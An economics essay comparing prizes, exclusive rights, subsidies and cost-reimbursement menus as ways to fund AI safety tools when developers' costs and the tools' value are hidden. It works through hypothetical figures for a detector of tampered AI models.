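# Prizes and exclusive rights as ways to fund AI safety tools when development costs are hidden

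## The funding problem and the two ways to pay

An AI safety tool is a method, program or test that lowers the risk from AI systems and that anyone can copy at almost no cost once it exists, but someone has to pay to develop it. A funder, such as a government, a foundation or a group of companies, can promise a prize, which is a payment for delivering a tool that meets stated conditions. Everyone may then use the tool for free. Alternatively, the funder can let the developer hold an exclusive right, which lets the developer decide who may use the tool and at what price, and earn money from users. That right may rest on a patent, a copyright, a licence or secrecy. Choosing between the two is a problem in mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules that work well when the people who follow them know things the rule-maker does not. In this case, the developer knows what the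 tool costs to build, but the funder doesn't.

Economists argued over the same choice long before software. *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 1998) describes how Europe nearly gave up patents in the nineteenth century. Holland repealed its patent law in 1869, Bismarck recommended abolition in Prussia, and the British MP Robert Macfie campaigned for the state to pay inventors cash rewards instead. John Stuart Mill defended patents, arguing that they leave nothing to an official's discretion and pay more for more useful inventions. Patents won, though Shavell and van Ypersele suspect this was due more to politics than to the merits.

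One hypothetical example is a program that detects tampering in an AI model. A hospital gets a model from a supplier and wants to know whether somebody along the way retrained it to misbehave on a secret cue. Comparing the model with a clean original would answer this, but the hospital doesn't have one. The figures given for the program below are also hypothetical.

### Why an ordinary market underfunds the tool

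Building the detector takes months of skilled work, but copying it takes seconds. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, generalized from that gap by treating invention as the production of information. If passing information on costs nothing, it is best to give it to everyone free, because any price above zero turns away someone the owner could have served at no cost. But a developer that depends on sales has no reason to build a tool that everyone gets free.

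Charging for the detector is also difficult. Without legal protection, the first hospital to buy it can copy it and undercut the developer. Buyers also cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. If the developer explains the method to convince a hospital's engineers, the hospital can use the method without buying the detector. A demonstration that keeps the method hidden solves part of this problem, but engineers who cannot inspect the detector have little reason to trust it against attacks that the demonstration left out.

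Property rights help only partly, because using an idea tends to reveal it and staff take what they know to their next employer. To the extent that the rights do hold, people use the information too little, a loss that free distribution would avoid. Arrow also points to risk. Nobody can predict the output of research from its inputs, and insurance against failure would reduce the effort to succeed. He concluded that allocating resources to research well requires funding from government or another body not governed by profit and loss.

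That is an argument for some incentive beyond the ordinary market, but not for any particular one. Gallini and Scotchmer (2001) make this point in *Intellectual Property*, their review of the theory. They add that trade secrecy, encryption or a head start in a market where everyone wants the same product can protect a developer well enough that it needs no formal reward. If the detector's developer can run it on its own servers and charge per scan, sales alone may fund it.

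The term "public good" combines two separate properties, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sets out the four combinations. An oil reserve is rival and excludable (a private good), while ocean fish are rival but non-excludable (a common good). A satellite network is non-rival but excludable (a club good), and a stable climate is non-rival and non-excludable (a public good).

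The detector is non-rival, because one hospital's scan doesn't make the next hospital's scan any less good. Whether it is excludable depends on how its developer chooses to release it. It is a club good if it stays on a private server and a public good if its code is published, so the choice between an exclusive right and a prize is largely a choice between these two. Blomquist and colleagues note that people can share evaluation tools and testing frameworks widely without losing value, but that countries may keep them private for the sake of a technological lead. They also expect markets to under-provide AI safety, because a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure and captures only part of the benefit. They base this on free-riding in fields such as climate, which makes a shortfall plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

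### What each method pays, and who bears the bill

Six symbols cover most of what follows.

- *c* is what the tool costs the developer to build.
- *v* is what the tool is worth in total, over its useful life, if everyone may use it free.
- *R* is the prize.
- *π* is the developer's profit, before development costs, from a full exclusive right, meaning one that lasts as long as the tool is useful.
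- *D* is the deadweight loss, the benefit that disappears when a price keeps out users whom the developer could have served at no cost.
- *λ* is the cost of funds, the extra loss from raising one dollar to pay a reward.

| | Prize | Exclusive right |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer gets | *R*, on delivery | *π*, from users, over time |
| Who bears the bill | taxpayers or donors | users who pay |
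| Who may use the tool | everyone, free | whoever pays the price |
| What society loses by paying this way | *λR* | *D* |

The last row leaves out *R* and *π* because they are transfers, in which one party's loss is the other's gain. With *λ* at 0.3, a prize of 50 moves 50 to the developer and causes a further loss of 15. For a government, this loss represents the work and trade that taxes discourage. For a foundation with a fixed budget, it represents the extra good that the same money would have done in its next-best use.

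Shavell and van Ypersele leave this cost out of their formal model and concede that including it weakens the case for rewards. They reply that an exclusive right is itself a kind of tax, and a bad one, because it raises money for research through a very high charge on one product, while an income tax spreads the burden over everything people buy. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, makes the same comparison for medicines. A patent can amount to a tax of several thousand percent on a new drug, which a planner who had to tax something to pay for research would hardly choose.

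Still, there is a case for making users pay. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that taxpayers might fairly object to paying for the development of computer games. An exclusive right makes the players pay instead. The objection is weaker for a tamper detector, to the extent that the detector also protects people who never use it.

### The numbers under linear demand

Suppose that 10,000 organisations could use the detector. The keenest would pay $20 for it, the least interested would pay nothing, and the rest are spread evenly in between. Economists call this linear demand. If the detector is free, everyone uses it and the average user gains $10. The total gain is $100,000, so *v* = 100 in thousands of dollars.

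If the developer has an exclusive right and must set one price for everyone, it picks $10. Half the organisations buy at that price, so revenue is 50 and *π* = 50. Revenue would be 48 at either $8, with 6,000 buyers, or $12, with 4,000. The 5,000 buyers at $10 value the tool at $15 on average, so they gain 25 in total. The 5,000 organisations that do not buy would have gained $5 each on average at no cost to anyone, so *D* = 25.

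The split does not depend on these particular figures. Write demand as *p = a − bq*, where *p* is the price and *q* the number of copies sold, and set the cost of a copy to zero. Then:

- free release yields *v = a²/2b*;
- revenue *(a − bq)q* peaks at *q = a/2b*, where the price is *a/2*;
- profit there is *a²/4b*, half of *v*;
- buyers keep *a²/8b*, a quarter of *v*, and the same amount is lost.

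*Prices and Deadweight Loss in Multiproduct Monopoly*, by Jin, Pech and Tröge, finds the same ratio for a seller of several related products. In the usual linear models, the deadweight loss is half the monopoly profit.

Real demand need not be linear. Kremer assumed that people's willingness to pay for a drug rises in proportion to their income and applied this to United States household incomes. He estimated the drug's social value at 2.7 times the monopolist's profit, compared with 2 times in the linear case. The ratio is higher because a few very rich patients would pay enormous sums, and a seller charging a single price collects little of that. The deadweight loss in his calculation was a quarter of profit and users' gain combined, compared with a third in the linear case. The 50, 25 and 25 are therefore best read as a convenient middle-sized example. A seller who could charge each user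 a different price would also earn more than 50 and turn fewer people away.

A shorter exclusive right reduces both the developer's profit and the deadweight loss. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) treats each as a fixed share of the tool's value in every period of protection. If the right covers half of the detector's useful life, with later years discounted, the developer earns 25 and the deadweight loss is 12.5.

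### If the funder could see everything

Gallini and Scotchmer's benchmark is the case where nothing is hidden and the funder knows both *c* and *v* for every project on offer. In that case, the funder can do better than exclusive rights by picking the projects with the largest net benefit and paying for them on delivery out of general revenue.

Suppose the detector costs 30 to develop. Under an exclusive right, the developer builds it, earns 50 and makes a profit of 20, users gain 25, and society's net gain is 45. With a prize of exactly 30 and free release, society gains 100 − 30 = 70, minus 30*λ* for raising the money. The exclusive right is better only if 30*λ* is more than 25, which means losing over 83 cents for every dollar raised. The benchmark therefore depends on the cost of funds, but that cost would have to be very high to overturn it in this example.

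If the detector costs 60, the developer won't build it under an exclusive right, because it would spend 60 to earn 50, although the tool is worth 100. A prize of 60 gets it built and leaves society better off as long as *λ* is below two thirds. If the detector costs 120, the funder, knowing both the cost and the value, declines to pay.

*c* should also include the cost of failed attempts. Maurer and Scotchmer cite a drug-industry estimate that fewer than one in five development efforts produces a drug. If one in five attempts to build a detector succeeds and each attempt costs 6, a prize paid only for success has to be at least 30.

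Paying only the developer's costs has a drawback when the developer can choose how much effort to make. Suppose a detector is worth 100, and spending 20 gives a 50 percent chance of a working one, while spending 35 gives a 70 percent chance. The extra 15 raises the expected value by 20, so it is worth spending. A developer who expects to earn 50 from an exclusive right would gain only 10 on average from the extra 15, so it spends 20. With a prize of 100, it would gain 20 on average, so it spends 35. Shavell and van Ypersele use this logic to show that if the funder knows the tool's value and pays all of it, the developer chooses the right amount of research and nobody faces a monopoly price. Their result ignores the cost of raising funds, which is far higher for a prize of 100 than for one that just covers the developer's spending.

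Any case for exclusive rights therefore has to start from something the funder cannot observe, though hidden cost alone is not enough. Cost is hard to observe. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that the relevant figure is the least that the result could have cost, whereas the developer's accounts record what it spent, including waste. If the funder reimburses whatever the accounts show, researchers may spend money on things the project doesn't need, such as trips to conferences at beach resorts. Laboratories also share staff and equipment among projects, so even the researcher may not know how much of the overhead belongs to the detector.

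### The standard assumptions

Most of the theory compares prizes with exclusive rights in a simplified setting.

- One developer could build the tool, and it is separate from the people who will use it.
- The tool's value is what its users would be willing to pay for it.
- A third party can verify that the developer has delivered what the funder asked for.
- The funder keeps its promise.

A contract can tie payment only to what a court can verify, which Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish from what an outsider can observe. For the detector, the funder could keep a secret collection of clean and tampered models and write into the contract how many tampered ones the program must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. A court can check a score of that kind, but it has a much harder time checking whether the detector is worth 100 or 40 to its users. Exclusive rights also require proof, since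 an owner who sues a copier has to show that the right covers the copy. But as Gallini and Scotchmer observe, that expense arises only when somebody goes to court, while a funder that wants to match its prizes to value has to assess every tool.

The promise matters because the developer has already spent its 30 by the time the detector works. A funder that then offers only 10 still gets the tool if the developer has nowhere else to take it. Kremer's result that direct subsidy beats monopoly depends on full commitment as well as shared information, and he warns that officials with discretion over payment may expropriate inventors once the costs are sunk. A developer who foresees this won't start. Clear terms that a court can enforce are one protection. Maurer and Scotchmer mention another, the reputation of a funder that gives prizes repeatedly and wants developers to take part in the next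 one.

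## Hidden cost alone: why it does not favour exclusive rights

Suppose the funder knows that the detector is worth 100 but cannot find out what it costs to build. It has only beliefs about how likely different costs are. *F(R)* is the probability that the cost is *R* or less, and the density, *f(R)*, measures how likely the cost is to be very close to *R*. Amounts are again hypothetical and in thousands of dollars.

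### The cut-off

The funder announces a prize of *R*. If the developer can build the detector for less than *R*, it gains by building, and if its cost is above *R*, it stays out. A prize therefore draws in every developer with *c* ≤ *R*, and the funder never has to learn *c*. (There is still only one developer. "Every developer" is shorthand for every cost that this one might turn out to have.)

A developer that builds the tool keeps *R − c*, which economists call its information rent. With a prize of 60, a developer whose cost is 35 keeps 25. The funder would rather pay 35, but it cannot tell this developer from one whose cost is 59.

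If raising money costs nothing extra, so that *λ* = 0, the best prize is *R = v*. If the tool is worth 100, a prize of 100 leads the developer to build whenever its cost is below 100, which is when the tool is worth more than it costs. The funder does not need to know the cost or the odds. Shavell and van Ypersele's argument for paying the tool's full value therefore still holds when the cost is hidden, though Gallini and Scotchmer limit it to cases where only one firm is qualified to do the research.

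The drawback is that the developer keeps the entire net gain. If its cost is 30, it keeps 70, and users gain only as much as the funder paid. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, describe the same idea for regulated monopolies, where a firm chooses the price that is best for society if the regulator promises it a payment equal to its customers' gains. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey for that economist's Nobel prize, objects that real governments care who gets the money and that public funds have other uses.

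Asking the developer for its cost doesn't help. If a higher answer brought a larger prize, every developer would give the highest answer. The funder could make exaggeration risky by rejecting some high claims at random, but it would then lose some tools worth having. When *F/f* rises with *R*, as it does for most distributions economists use, no such scheme improves on one well-chosen prize.

### The best prize when money is costly

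When *λ* is above zero, a larger prize gets the tool built more often but also wastes money on developers who would have built it for less. Suppose the funder raises the prize by a small step. Three things change:

- With a probability proportional to *f(R)*, the step brings in a developer that would otherwise have stayed out. Its tool adds *v − R*, because its cost is almost exactly *R*.
- The funder now has to pay that developer, which wastes *λR*.
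- With probability *F(R)*, the developer would have built the tool anyway. The extra money is then a pure transfer, but raising it still wastes *λ* per dollar.

The best prize is the one at which the gain just covers the two losses, or *f(R)(v − R) = λRf(R) + λF(R)*. Dividing by *f(R)* and rearranging gives

*v = (1 + λ)R + λF(R)/f(R)*.

A philanthropist may care about users and its own budget but give no weight to the developer's profit. Leaving the cost of funds aside, it wants to make *(v − R)F(R)* as large as possible, and its best prize satisfies

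*v = R + F(R)/f(R)*.

This funder loses a full dollar on each extra dollar paid to a developer that would have built anyway, while a government with *λ* = 0.3 loses only 30 cents. In the literature on regulation, some models put less weight on the firm's profit and others make public money costly. Armstrong and Sappington review both approaches and find that they lead to similar conclusions.

Suppose that every cost between 0 and 100 is equally likely. The chance that the cost is at most *R* is then *R* percent, and *F/f* equals *R*. The government's formula becomes 100 = (1 + 2*λ*)*R*. At *λ* = 0.3, this gives a prize of 62.5.

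| | Reward to developer | Chance that the tool gets built | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prize, *λ* = 0 | 100 | 100% | 50 |
| Best prize, *λ* = 0.3 | 62.5 | 62.5% | 31.25 |
| Best prize, *λ* = 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Best prize, *λ* = 1 | 33.3 | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| Full exclusive right | 50 | 50% | 25 |

The welfare figure for *λ* = 0.3 is the sum of *v − c* over all costs up to 62.5, about 43, minus about 11.7 for the cost of funds. The full exclusive right pays 50, so developers with costs up to 50 build the tool. Each tool is worth 75 after the deadweight loss of 25 and costs 25 to build on average. The net gain is therefore 50 when a tool is built, which happens half the time, so expected welfare is 25.

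The philanthropist's formula becomes 100 = 2*R*, so its best prize is 50. The philanthropist turns away a developer with a cost of 60, even though the tool is worth 100, because a prize high enough to attract that developer would also overpay all those with lower costs.

The value of *λ* matters a great deal here. Armstrong and Sappington cite the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont's suggestion that it is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones. *How to Motivate Fundamental Innovation* (Bayar, Chemmanur and Liu, 2016) also uses 0.3 as an average for the United States. These figures describe taxation, so a foundation would need its own estimate.

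### A prize and an exclusive right that pay the same

The table compares rewards of different sizes. A fairer comparison is between a prize of *R* and an exclusive right that lasts just long enough to earn the developer *R*. That right lasts for a fraction *R/π* of the tool's useful life. Shortening the right reduces profit and deadweight loss in the same proportion, so it causes a deadweight loss of *(D/π)R*.

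Both rewards are worth *R* to the developer. It builds in the same cases and keeps the same rent, so the two differ only in what they waste. The prize wastes *λR* and the exclusive right wastes *(D/π)R*, which means that the prize is better whenever

*λ < D/π*.

Under linear demand, *D* is 25 and *π* is 50, so the prize wastes less if *λ* is below 0.5. For example, paying the developer 40 wastes 12 with a prize at *λ* = 0.3 and 20 with an exclusive right.

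The prize's expected advantage is *F(R)* × *R* × (*D/π − λ*). The distribution of costs enters only through *F(R)*, which can change the size of that advantage but not its sign. Which reward is better therefore does not depend on whether the funder expects the tool to be cheap or expensive, or has no idea. It also does not depend on how much weight the funder gives to the developer's profit, since that profit is the same under both rewards.

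An exclusive right cannot sort low-cost developers from high-cost ones, because the developer has already spent the money by the time the right is worth anything. A developer that spent 20 on the detector and one that spent 45 would earn the same from the same right, so no length of protection appeals to one more than to the other. Hidden cost therefore gives the funder no reason to offer an exclusive right.

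The comparison above covers only rewards up to *π*. An exclusive right cannot pay more than the tool can earn, but a prize can. Suppose engineers are sure that the detector will cost between 52 and 60, with every figure equally likely. Nobody will build it for an exclusive right worth 50. A prize of 60 always gets it built, at an average cost of 56. Even at *λ* = 0.6, where the rule above favours exclusive rights, society gains 100 − 56 − 36 = 8. A *λ* below *D/π* is therefore sufficient for the prize to win, but not necessary.

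The figure of 0.5 depends on demand and on how the developer charges. Kremer's estimates for medicines, in which value is 2.7 times profit, imply a *D/π* of about 0.54. Price discrimination lowers the ratio. Suppose the detector's developer can identify the keener half of its customers and charges them $10, and charges the rest $5. It then earns 62.5, and the deadweight loss falls to 6.25. *D/π* is now 0.1, and at *λ* = 0.3 the exclusive right wastes less than a prize of the same size. Software companies often charge large and small customers different prices, so this exception may matter for safety tools. But it would hold even if the funder knew *c* exactly, so it does not depend on cost being hidden.

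### De Laat's two results

De Laat (1997), in *Patents or Prizes*, also concluded that the trade-off between patents and prizes stays the same when only the developer knows what the research costs. He found that patents do relatively worse when the government knows less than the developer about the market. The second result seems odd because economists usually defend patents on the ground that developers know their markets better than officials do.

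In de Laat's model, when the market is hidden from the government, it can still see the cost and check which invention the developer has made. Gallini and Scotchmer describe a simplified version in which the sponsor asks the developer what the tool will be worth and repays the development cost if the stated value exceeds it. The developer makes no profit whatever it answers, so it gains nothing by lying.

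An example shows why patents work less well when the government doesn't know the market's size. Suppose everyone knows that the detector costs 30, and its market is equally likely to be small (*v* = 100, *π* = 50) or large (*v* = 200, *π* = 100). A government that can see the market makes the exclusive right last just long enough to earn the developer 30, which is 60 percent of the tool's life in the small market and 30 percent in the large one. The deadweight loss is 15 in both.

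A government that does not know the size of the market has to allow 60 percent in case the market is small. If the market turns out to be large, the developer earns 60 and the deadweight loss is 30, which raises the average loss from 15 to 22.5. A prize of 30 gets the tool built in either case and, at *λ* = 0.3, always wastes 9.

Price regulation works similarly. Armstrong and Sappington show in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information* that a firm with private knowledge of its costs earns a rent from it, while a firm with private knowledge of demand need not. If the regulator knows the cost function, and serving one more customer never gets cheaper as output grows, it can achieve the full-information result and leave the firm no rent. The detector meets the second condition because every copy costs nothing to make. The regulator would order free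 release and pay the development cost.

De Laat's reporting scheme is fragile, however. A developer that earns nothing whether it lies or tells the truth has no reason to prefer either, so a small benefit from being funded, such as keeping its staff together, would lead it to exaggerate. Gallini and Scotchmer raise a more serious objection. The researcher can spend the money on something else and deliver a shoddy product unless the sponsor can verify the value afterwards or check that the researcher is investing as promised. They see a case for exclusive rights mainly where the sponsor can observe neither cost nor value.

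### Charging users a little

Instead of shortening an exclusive right to make it pay less, the funder could let it last for the tool's whole life but cap the price. Gallini and Scotchmer discuss a 1990 model by Richard Gilbert and Carl Shapiro in which a long right with a low price does less harm than a short right with a monopoly price, if imitation is not a concern.

In the detector example, a developer with a shortened right earns 30 by charging $10 for 60 percent of the tool's life, which wastes 15. Capping the price at about $3.70 for the tool's whole life also earns the developer 30 but wastes only 3.4, because the few organisations it turns away would have gained little from the tool. At *λ* = 0.3, a prize of 30 wastes 9, and a capped price wastes less than a prize of the same size for any reward up to about 47.

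So the rule that compares *λ* with *D/π* applies to rights that a funder shortens, and a funder that can cap prices has a stronger alternative. The best prize is still slightly better in the example with costs spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best capped price is about $6.70, which pays the developer about 44.5 and gives expected welfare of 29.6. The best prize gives 31.25 because it can also attract developers whose costs are higher than any price could cover.

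Combining a cash prize with revenue from users does better than a prize or exclusive rights alone. Armstrong and Sappington give the standard pricing rule for a fully informed regulator when public money is costly to raise. The price should exceed the cost of serving a customer, by more when *λ* is higher and when customers are less sensitive to price. For the detector at *λ* = 0.3, this gives a price of $3.75. The developer would earn about 30 from users, and the funder would top this up with cash. If the development cost is hidden and spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best price is still $3.75, the best top-up is about 35.5 and expected welfare is about 34.9.

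The price stays the same because the developer's hidden cost is a one-off expense. The funder accounts for it in the size of the total reward, so the price only has to balance the harm to users against the harm from taxes. Both calculations assume that the funder knows demand well enough to set the cap and can enforce it.

### When the cost of serving each user is hidden

Some tools cost something with each use. If the detector has to run on the developer's computers, each scan uses processing time, and the funder may not know how much. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) solves a similar problem. In its model, a regulator asks the firm for its cost, then uses the answer to set a price and a subsidy so that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting.

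Armstrong and Sappington's version with two possible costs can be applied to the detector. Suppose a scan costs $2 or $6, with equal odds. If the regulator set the price equal to the cost the firm reported and paid no subsidy, a firm with a cost of $2 would report $6. It would then sell 7,000 scans and make $4 on each, or $28,000 in all. To get an honest report, the regulator has to pay the low-cost firm as much as it could gain by lying.

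The regulator can make lying less attractive by raising the price that goes with a report of $6, since the firm then sells fewer scans on which to use its advantage. The best price after a high report is the reported cost plus

*φ*/(1 − *φ*) × (1 − *α*) × *Δ*,

where *φ* is the probability that the firm has the low cost, *α* is the weight that the regulator gives to the firm's profit, and *Δ* is the difference between the two costs. A regulator that gives profit no weight adds $4 in this example and sets a price of $10. The low-cost firm's rent falls to $20,000. In return, when the cost really is $6, the 2,000 customers who would have bought at prices between $6 and $10 go without, and lose $4,000 in total. After a report of $2 the price is simply $2, because a high-cost firm has no wish to pretend that its cost is low.

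By setting the best prize, 50, the philanthropist likewise gives up some worthwhile output from high-cost developers in order to pay low-cost ones less. When the cost of each scan is hidden, the funder gives up sales at the margin, but when the development cost is hidden, it gives up whole projects, because the tool either exists or it doesn't.

Baron and Myerson's regulator sometimes sets the price of a scan above its cost, but it does so to reduce the firm's profit, so this is not an argument for exclusive rights. An unregulated owner facing the same demand would charge $11 when a scan costs $2, and $13 when it costs $6.

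### Paying part of the bill

A prize leaves the developer a rent because it pays the same amount whatever the tool cost. A funder could instead reimburse the developer's costs, which would remove the rent but also the developer's reason to save money. Laffont and Tirole (1986) analysed this trade-off in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*. In their model, the government sees the final bill but can't tell whether a high bill reflects a hard job or a careless manager.

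The Royal Swedish Academy describes a version in which the government buys one public good and users pay nothing, which fits a safety tool released for free. The final cost is the firm's underlying cost minus what the manager saves through effort, which the manager dislikes. The best scheme is a menu of contracts. Under each contract, the government pays a lump sum plus a fixed share of any overrun beyond the cost the firm announced at the start. A firm that announces the lowest possible cost gets a fixed price and bears any overrun itself. The government shares the overruns of firms that announce higher costs, so those firms have less incentive to save. Firms choose the contract meant for them because a fixed price attracts only firms that expect low costs.

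In this example, the developer is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient. Without any effort to reduce costs, the detector costs the efficient developer 40 and the inefficient one 60. Careful management would cut either cost by 6, but the effort would be as burdensome to the manager as losing 3. The funder wants the detector whichever type the developer is, and *λ* is 0.3.

| | Average payment | Average real cost, including effort | Real cost plus cost of funds |
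|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 57 | 57 | 47 | 64.1 |
| Full reimbursement | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Choice of 37 fixed or full reimbursement | 48.5 | 48.5 | 63.05 |

A fixed price of 57 makes both developers careful but gives the efficient one a rent of 20. Full reimbursement pays no rent, but neither developer cuts costs. If the funder offers a choice, the efficient developer takes a fixed price of 37 (or slightly more, to break the tie) and manages carefully. The inefficient one would lose money at that price, so it asks for reimbursement and wastes a net 3. The funder accepts this waste because the fixed price needed to prevent it would overpay the efficient developer by 20.

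With only two types of developer, one fixed price can be tailored to the efficient one and leave it almost no rent. If costs could be anywhere from 40 to 60, a fixed price tailored to a developer in the middle would overpay every developer with lower costs, which is why nearly every firm in the full model earns some rent.

A menu with a different contract for every possible cost would be hard to run. A simpler menu offers only a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement. The Academy reports William Rogerson's (2003) result that this menu always achieves at least three quarters of the surplus from the best possible menu, if all costs are equally likely and the manager's dislike of effort follows a quadratic curve. The Academy also cites a study of French public transport by Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi, who estimated that offering operators this kind of choice would raise welfare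 significantly. Bus networks have far more predictable costs than research, so the study gives only modest support for using such menus to buy new safety methods.

All of these schemes require an estimate of the range of possible costs, which regulators have sometimes made using engineering models. An AI funder could ask independent engineers how much staff time and computing a tool should need. If their answers narrowed the range, the funder could rely more on fixed prices.

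### What happens to the bills

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government sees the true bill, but in practice a developer can inflate it. *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) lists ways to do this, such as higher salaries and expense claims, equipment from other projects, and unreported savings. It cites a 1989 case in which the United States government recovered $200 million from the defence contractor Sundstrand after a court found that the company had mixed commercial costs with government ones.

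The scale of padding is hard to judge because firms hide it. A 1984 audit by the Pentagon's inspector-general found inflated charges for spare parts and tools in more than a third of cases, but the overcharging came to only 6 percent of the equipment's value. Accounting rules also partly explain some of the famous high prices. Much of the price of a $436 hammer was overhead and labour costs that Pentagon regulations required the contractor to include.

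In Bougheas and Worrall's model, the regulator sees only the total bill, and the firm gains something from each dollar of padding, but less than a dollar. They find that the best contract allows some padding and that high-cost firms pad more than low-cost ones. To stop padding completely, the regulator would have to pay every firm a fixed sum high enough to cover the most expensive firm's costs, which would leave the cheaper firms with very large rents. They infer that padding alone does not prove a breach of contract, since the contract may have allowed for it.

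A prize for a working tool avoids the issue. The funder never looks at the developer's bills, so the developer gains nothing by inflating them. However, the developer keeps any excess of the prize over its costs as rent.

### Subsidies before the work, or a prize after it

A subsidy pays the developer before anyone knows whether the tool will work. Bayar and colleagues compare subsidies with prizes in a model where many firms could try to develop an innovation and their costs are spread evenly upward from zero. The firms capture only part of the innovation's value, and users get the rest. Employees divert a fraction of any subsidy to themselves, which they cannot do with a prize.

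When the government can see each firm's cost, it can set each subsidy just high enough to make the project worthwhile for that firm, while a prize pays every firm the same. Subsidies therefore do better as long as employees skim little. If firms earn nothing from sales and employees skim nothing, the formulas imply that subsidies bring in 1/(1 + *λ*) of the efficient number of firms, or 77 percent at *λ* = 0.3, and a prize brings in 1/(1 + 2*λ*), or 62.5 percent.

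The second figure matches the best prize of 62.5 in the detector example, where the costs follow the same pattern. If the detector's funder could see the cost *c*, it would pay exactly *c* whenever *c* was below 77, and expected welfare would be 38.5. With the cost hidden, the best prize gives 31.25. Hidden cost therefore lowers expected welfare by about 7 within the prize system, and switching to a full exclusive right would lower it further, to 25.

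Waste can also erase the advantage of subsidies. In the same case, subsidies and the prize do equally well when employees skim about 19 percent of each subsidy. Above that level the prize is better, even though the government can see every cost.

When the government can't see costs, it can't give each firm the right amount, and it may pay firms that could never have developed the innovation. Bayar and colleagues conclude that a flat prize then does better over a wide range of conditions, even with little skimming. Their model assumes that all firms can finance the work until the prize arrives. But a small safety group without savings or investors might have to turn down a prize that would more than cover its costs.

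A funder can also divide a fixed budget between a prize and subsidies that make the competing firms more efficient. Fu, Lu and Lu (2012), in *Incentivizing R&D*, find that the harder the innovation, the more of the budget should go to subsidies.

A prize alone is not the best reward when the hidden cost is that of maintaining the tool. A tamper detector needs updating as attackers learn to avoid it, and the funder may not know what that work costs. Whoever gets the maintenance contract will then earn an information rent. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) shows that a buyer who cannot verify research effort and does not know the cost of implementation can use the follow-on contract as part of the innovator's reward. In awarding the contract, the buyer should favour the innovator if the innovation is valuable enough and put the innovator at a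 disadvantage if it is not. Since somebody will earn the rent, it may as well be the developer whose effort the buyer wants to encourage. Such a contract gives the developer the exclusive job of maintaining the detector, while hospitals still use it free.

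## When the value is hidden as well

In most of the examples so far, the funder knows the detector is worth 100. In practice, it may have little idea. Some proposed tools will turn out to protect thousands of organisations, and others will interest nobody. The developer can usually guess a tool's value better than the funder can, because it knows what the tool does and who has been asking for it.

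A flat prize makes no use of that knowledge. Suppose a funder offers 60 for any new program that finds tampering. A developer whose tool is worth 20 and costs 40 would build it and keep 20, although society would lose 20. A developer whose tool is worth 300 and costs 90 would not build it, although society would gain 210. With an exclusive right and linear demand, the first developer would earn 10 before costs and the second 150, so only the second would build. The funder would not have to judge the value of either tool.

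*Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay* (Weyl and Tirole, 2012) traces this argument to Adam Smith, who in 1762 called monopoly profit a reward "precisely proportional to the merit of the invention". He was right under linear demand, where profit is always half the tool's value. Gallini and Scotchmer consider this the most important virtue of exclusive rights. Firms use what they know to choose projects, and they lose their own money if they choose badly.

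The argument still needs the cost to be hidden too, since a funder that knew either figure could base its payment on that one.

### Patents, prizes and research contracts

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) was the first paper to formally compare patents, prizes and research contracts when researchers know more than the government. According to Shavell and van Ypersele's summary, Wright found that prizes are better than patents if the government's information is good enough.

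Under a research contract, the funder chooses a project and a researcher and pays for the work. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that a funder that can negotiate with each firm must do at least as well as one that offers every firm the same prize. But the funder has to identify worthwhile projects itself, and negotiating takes time and money. The US National Institutes of Health pay researchers in advance and don't take the money back if a project fails. Researchers still have a reason to work hard, because their next grant depends on what they did with the last one.

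Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, quote Wright's warning that his case for patents fails unless the funder has to set its terms before it learns what the developer knows. If the funder can wait and see how useful the detector is, it can pay more for a better one without letting anybody charge for it.

Shavell and van Ypersele go further and argue for comparing what the developer knows before it starts with what the government can learn afterwards. Developers often have only a rough idea of demand when they commit their money. In Shavell and van Ypersele's model, which treats public money as free, a reward based on later sales figures always beats an exclusive right if the government can learn at least as much from those figures as the developer knew at the start. The rest of this section deals mainly with funders that can't wait, or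 that can't learn enough by waiting.

### What the buyer knows

Brennan and colleagues classify ways of paying for innovation by how precisely the buyer knows what it wants and by who bears the risk.

| | Objective unspecified | Objective known | Objective and solution known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers bear all the risk | Patents | Market solutions | Off-the-shelf purchases |
| Buyer shares the risk | Research grants | Prizes | Procurement contracts |

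A prize suits a funder that can describe the problem but not the solution. For example, the funder can require a detector to reach a certain test score and leave the method open. But a funder cannot write prize conditions for a safety method that nobody has thought of, whereas patent law can reward inventions that no official foresaw.

In their model, a developer can build either the detector that the funder wants or an alternative that pays better. Suppose the funder values the detector at 100 more than the alternative and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the developer would otherwise build the alternative. A prize then gains the funder 80 on average, so it should pay at most 80, less any cost of taking on the risk. The developer needs at least 60 to cover its costs of 30, the profit of 25 that it gives up on the alternative, and perhaps 5 for the risk that costs overrun. If the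 funder has no cost of taking on the risk, any prize between 60 and 80 works. If the funder instead thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the developer would build the detector anyway, it should pay at most 50, which is less than the developer needs, so no prize is worth offering.

The prize also replaces uncertain sales with a fixed payment. This usually reduces the developer's risk but can increase it. If tools that are expensive to build also tend to sell well, high revenue offsets high cost under a patent, and a fixed prize removes that protection. The model leaves out the risk that the work fails and the developer gets no prize.

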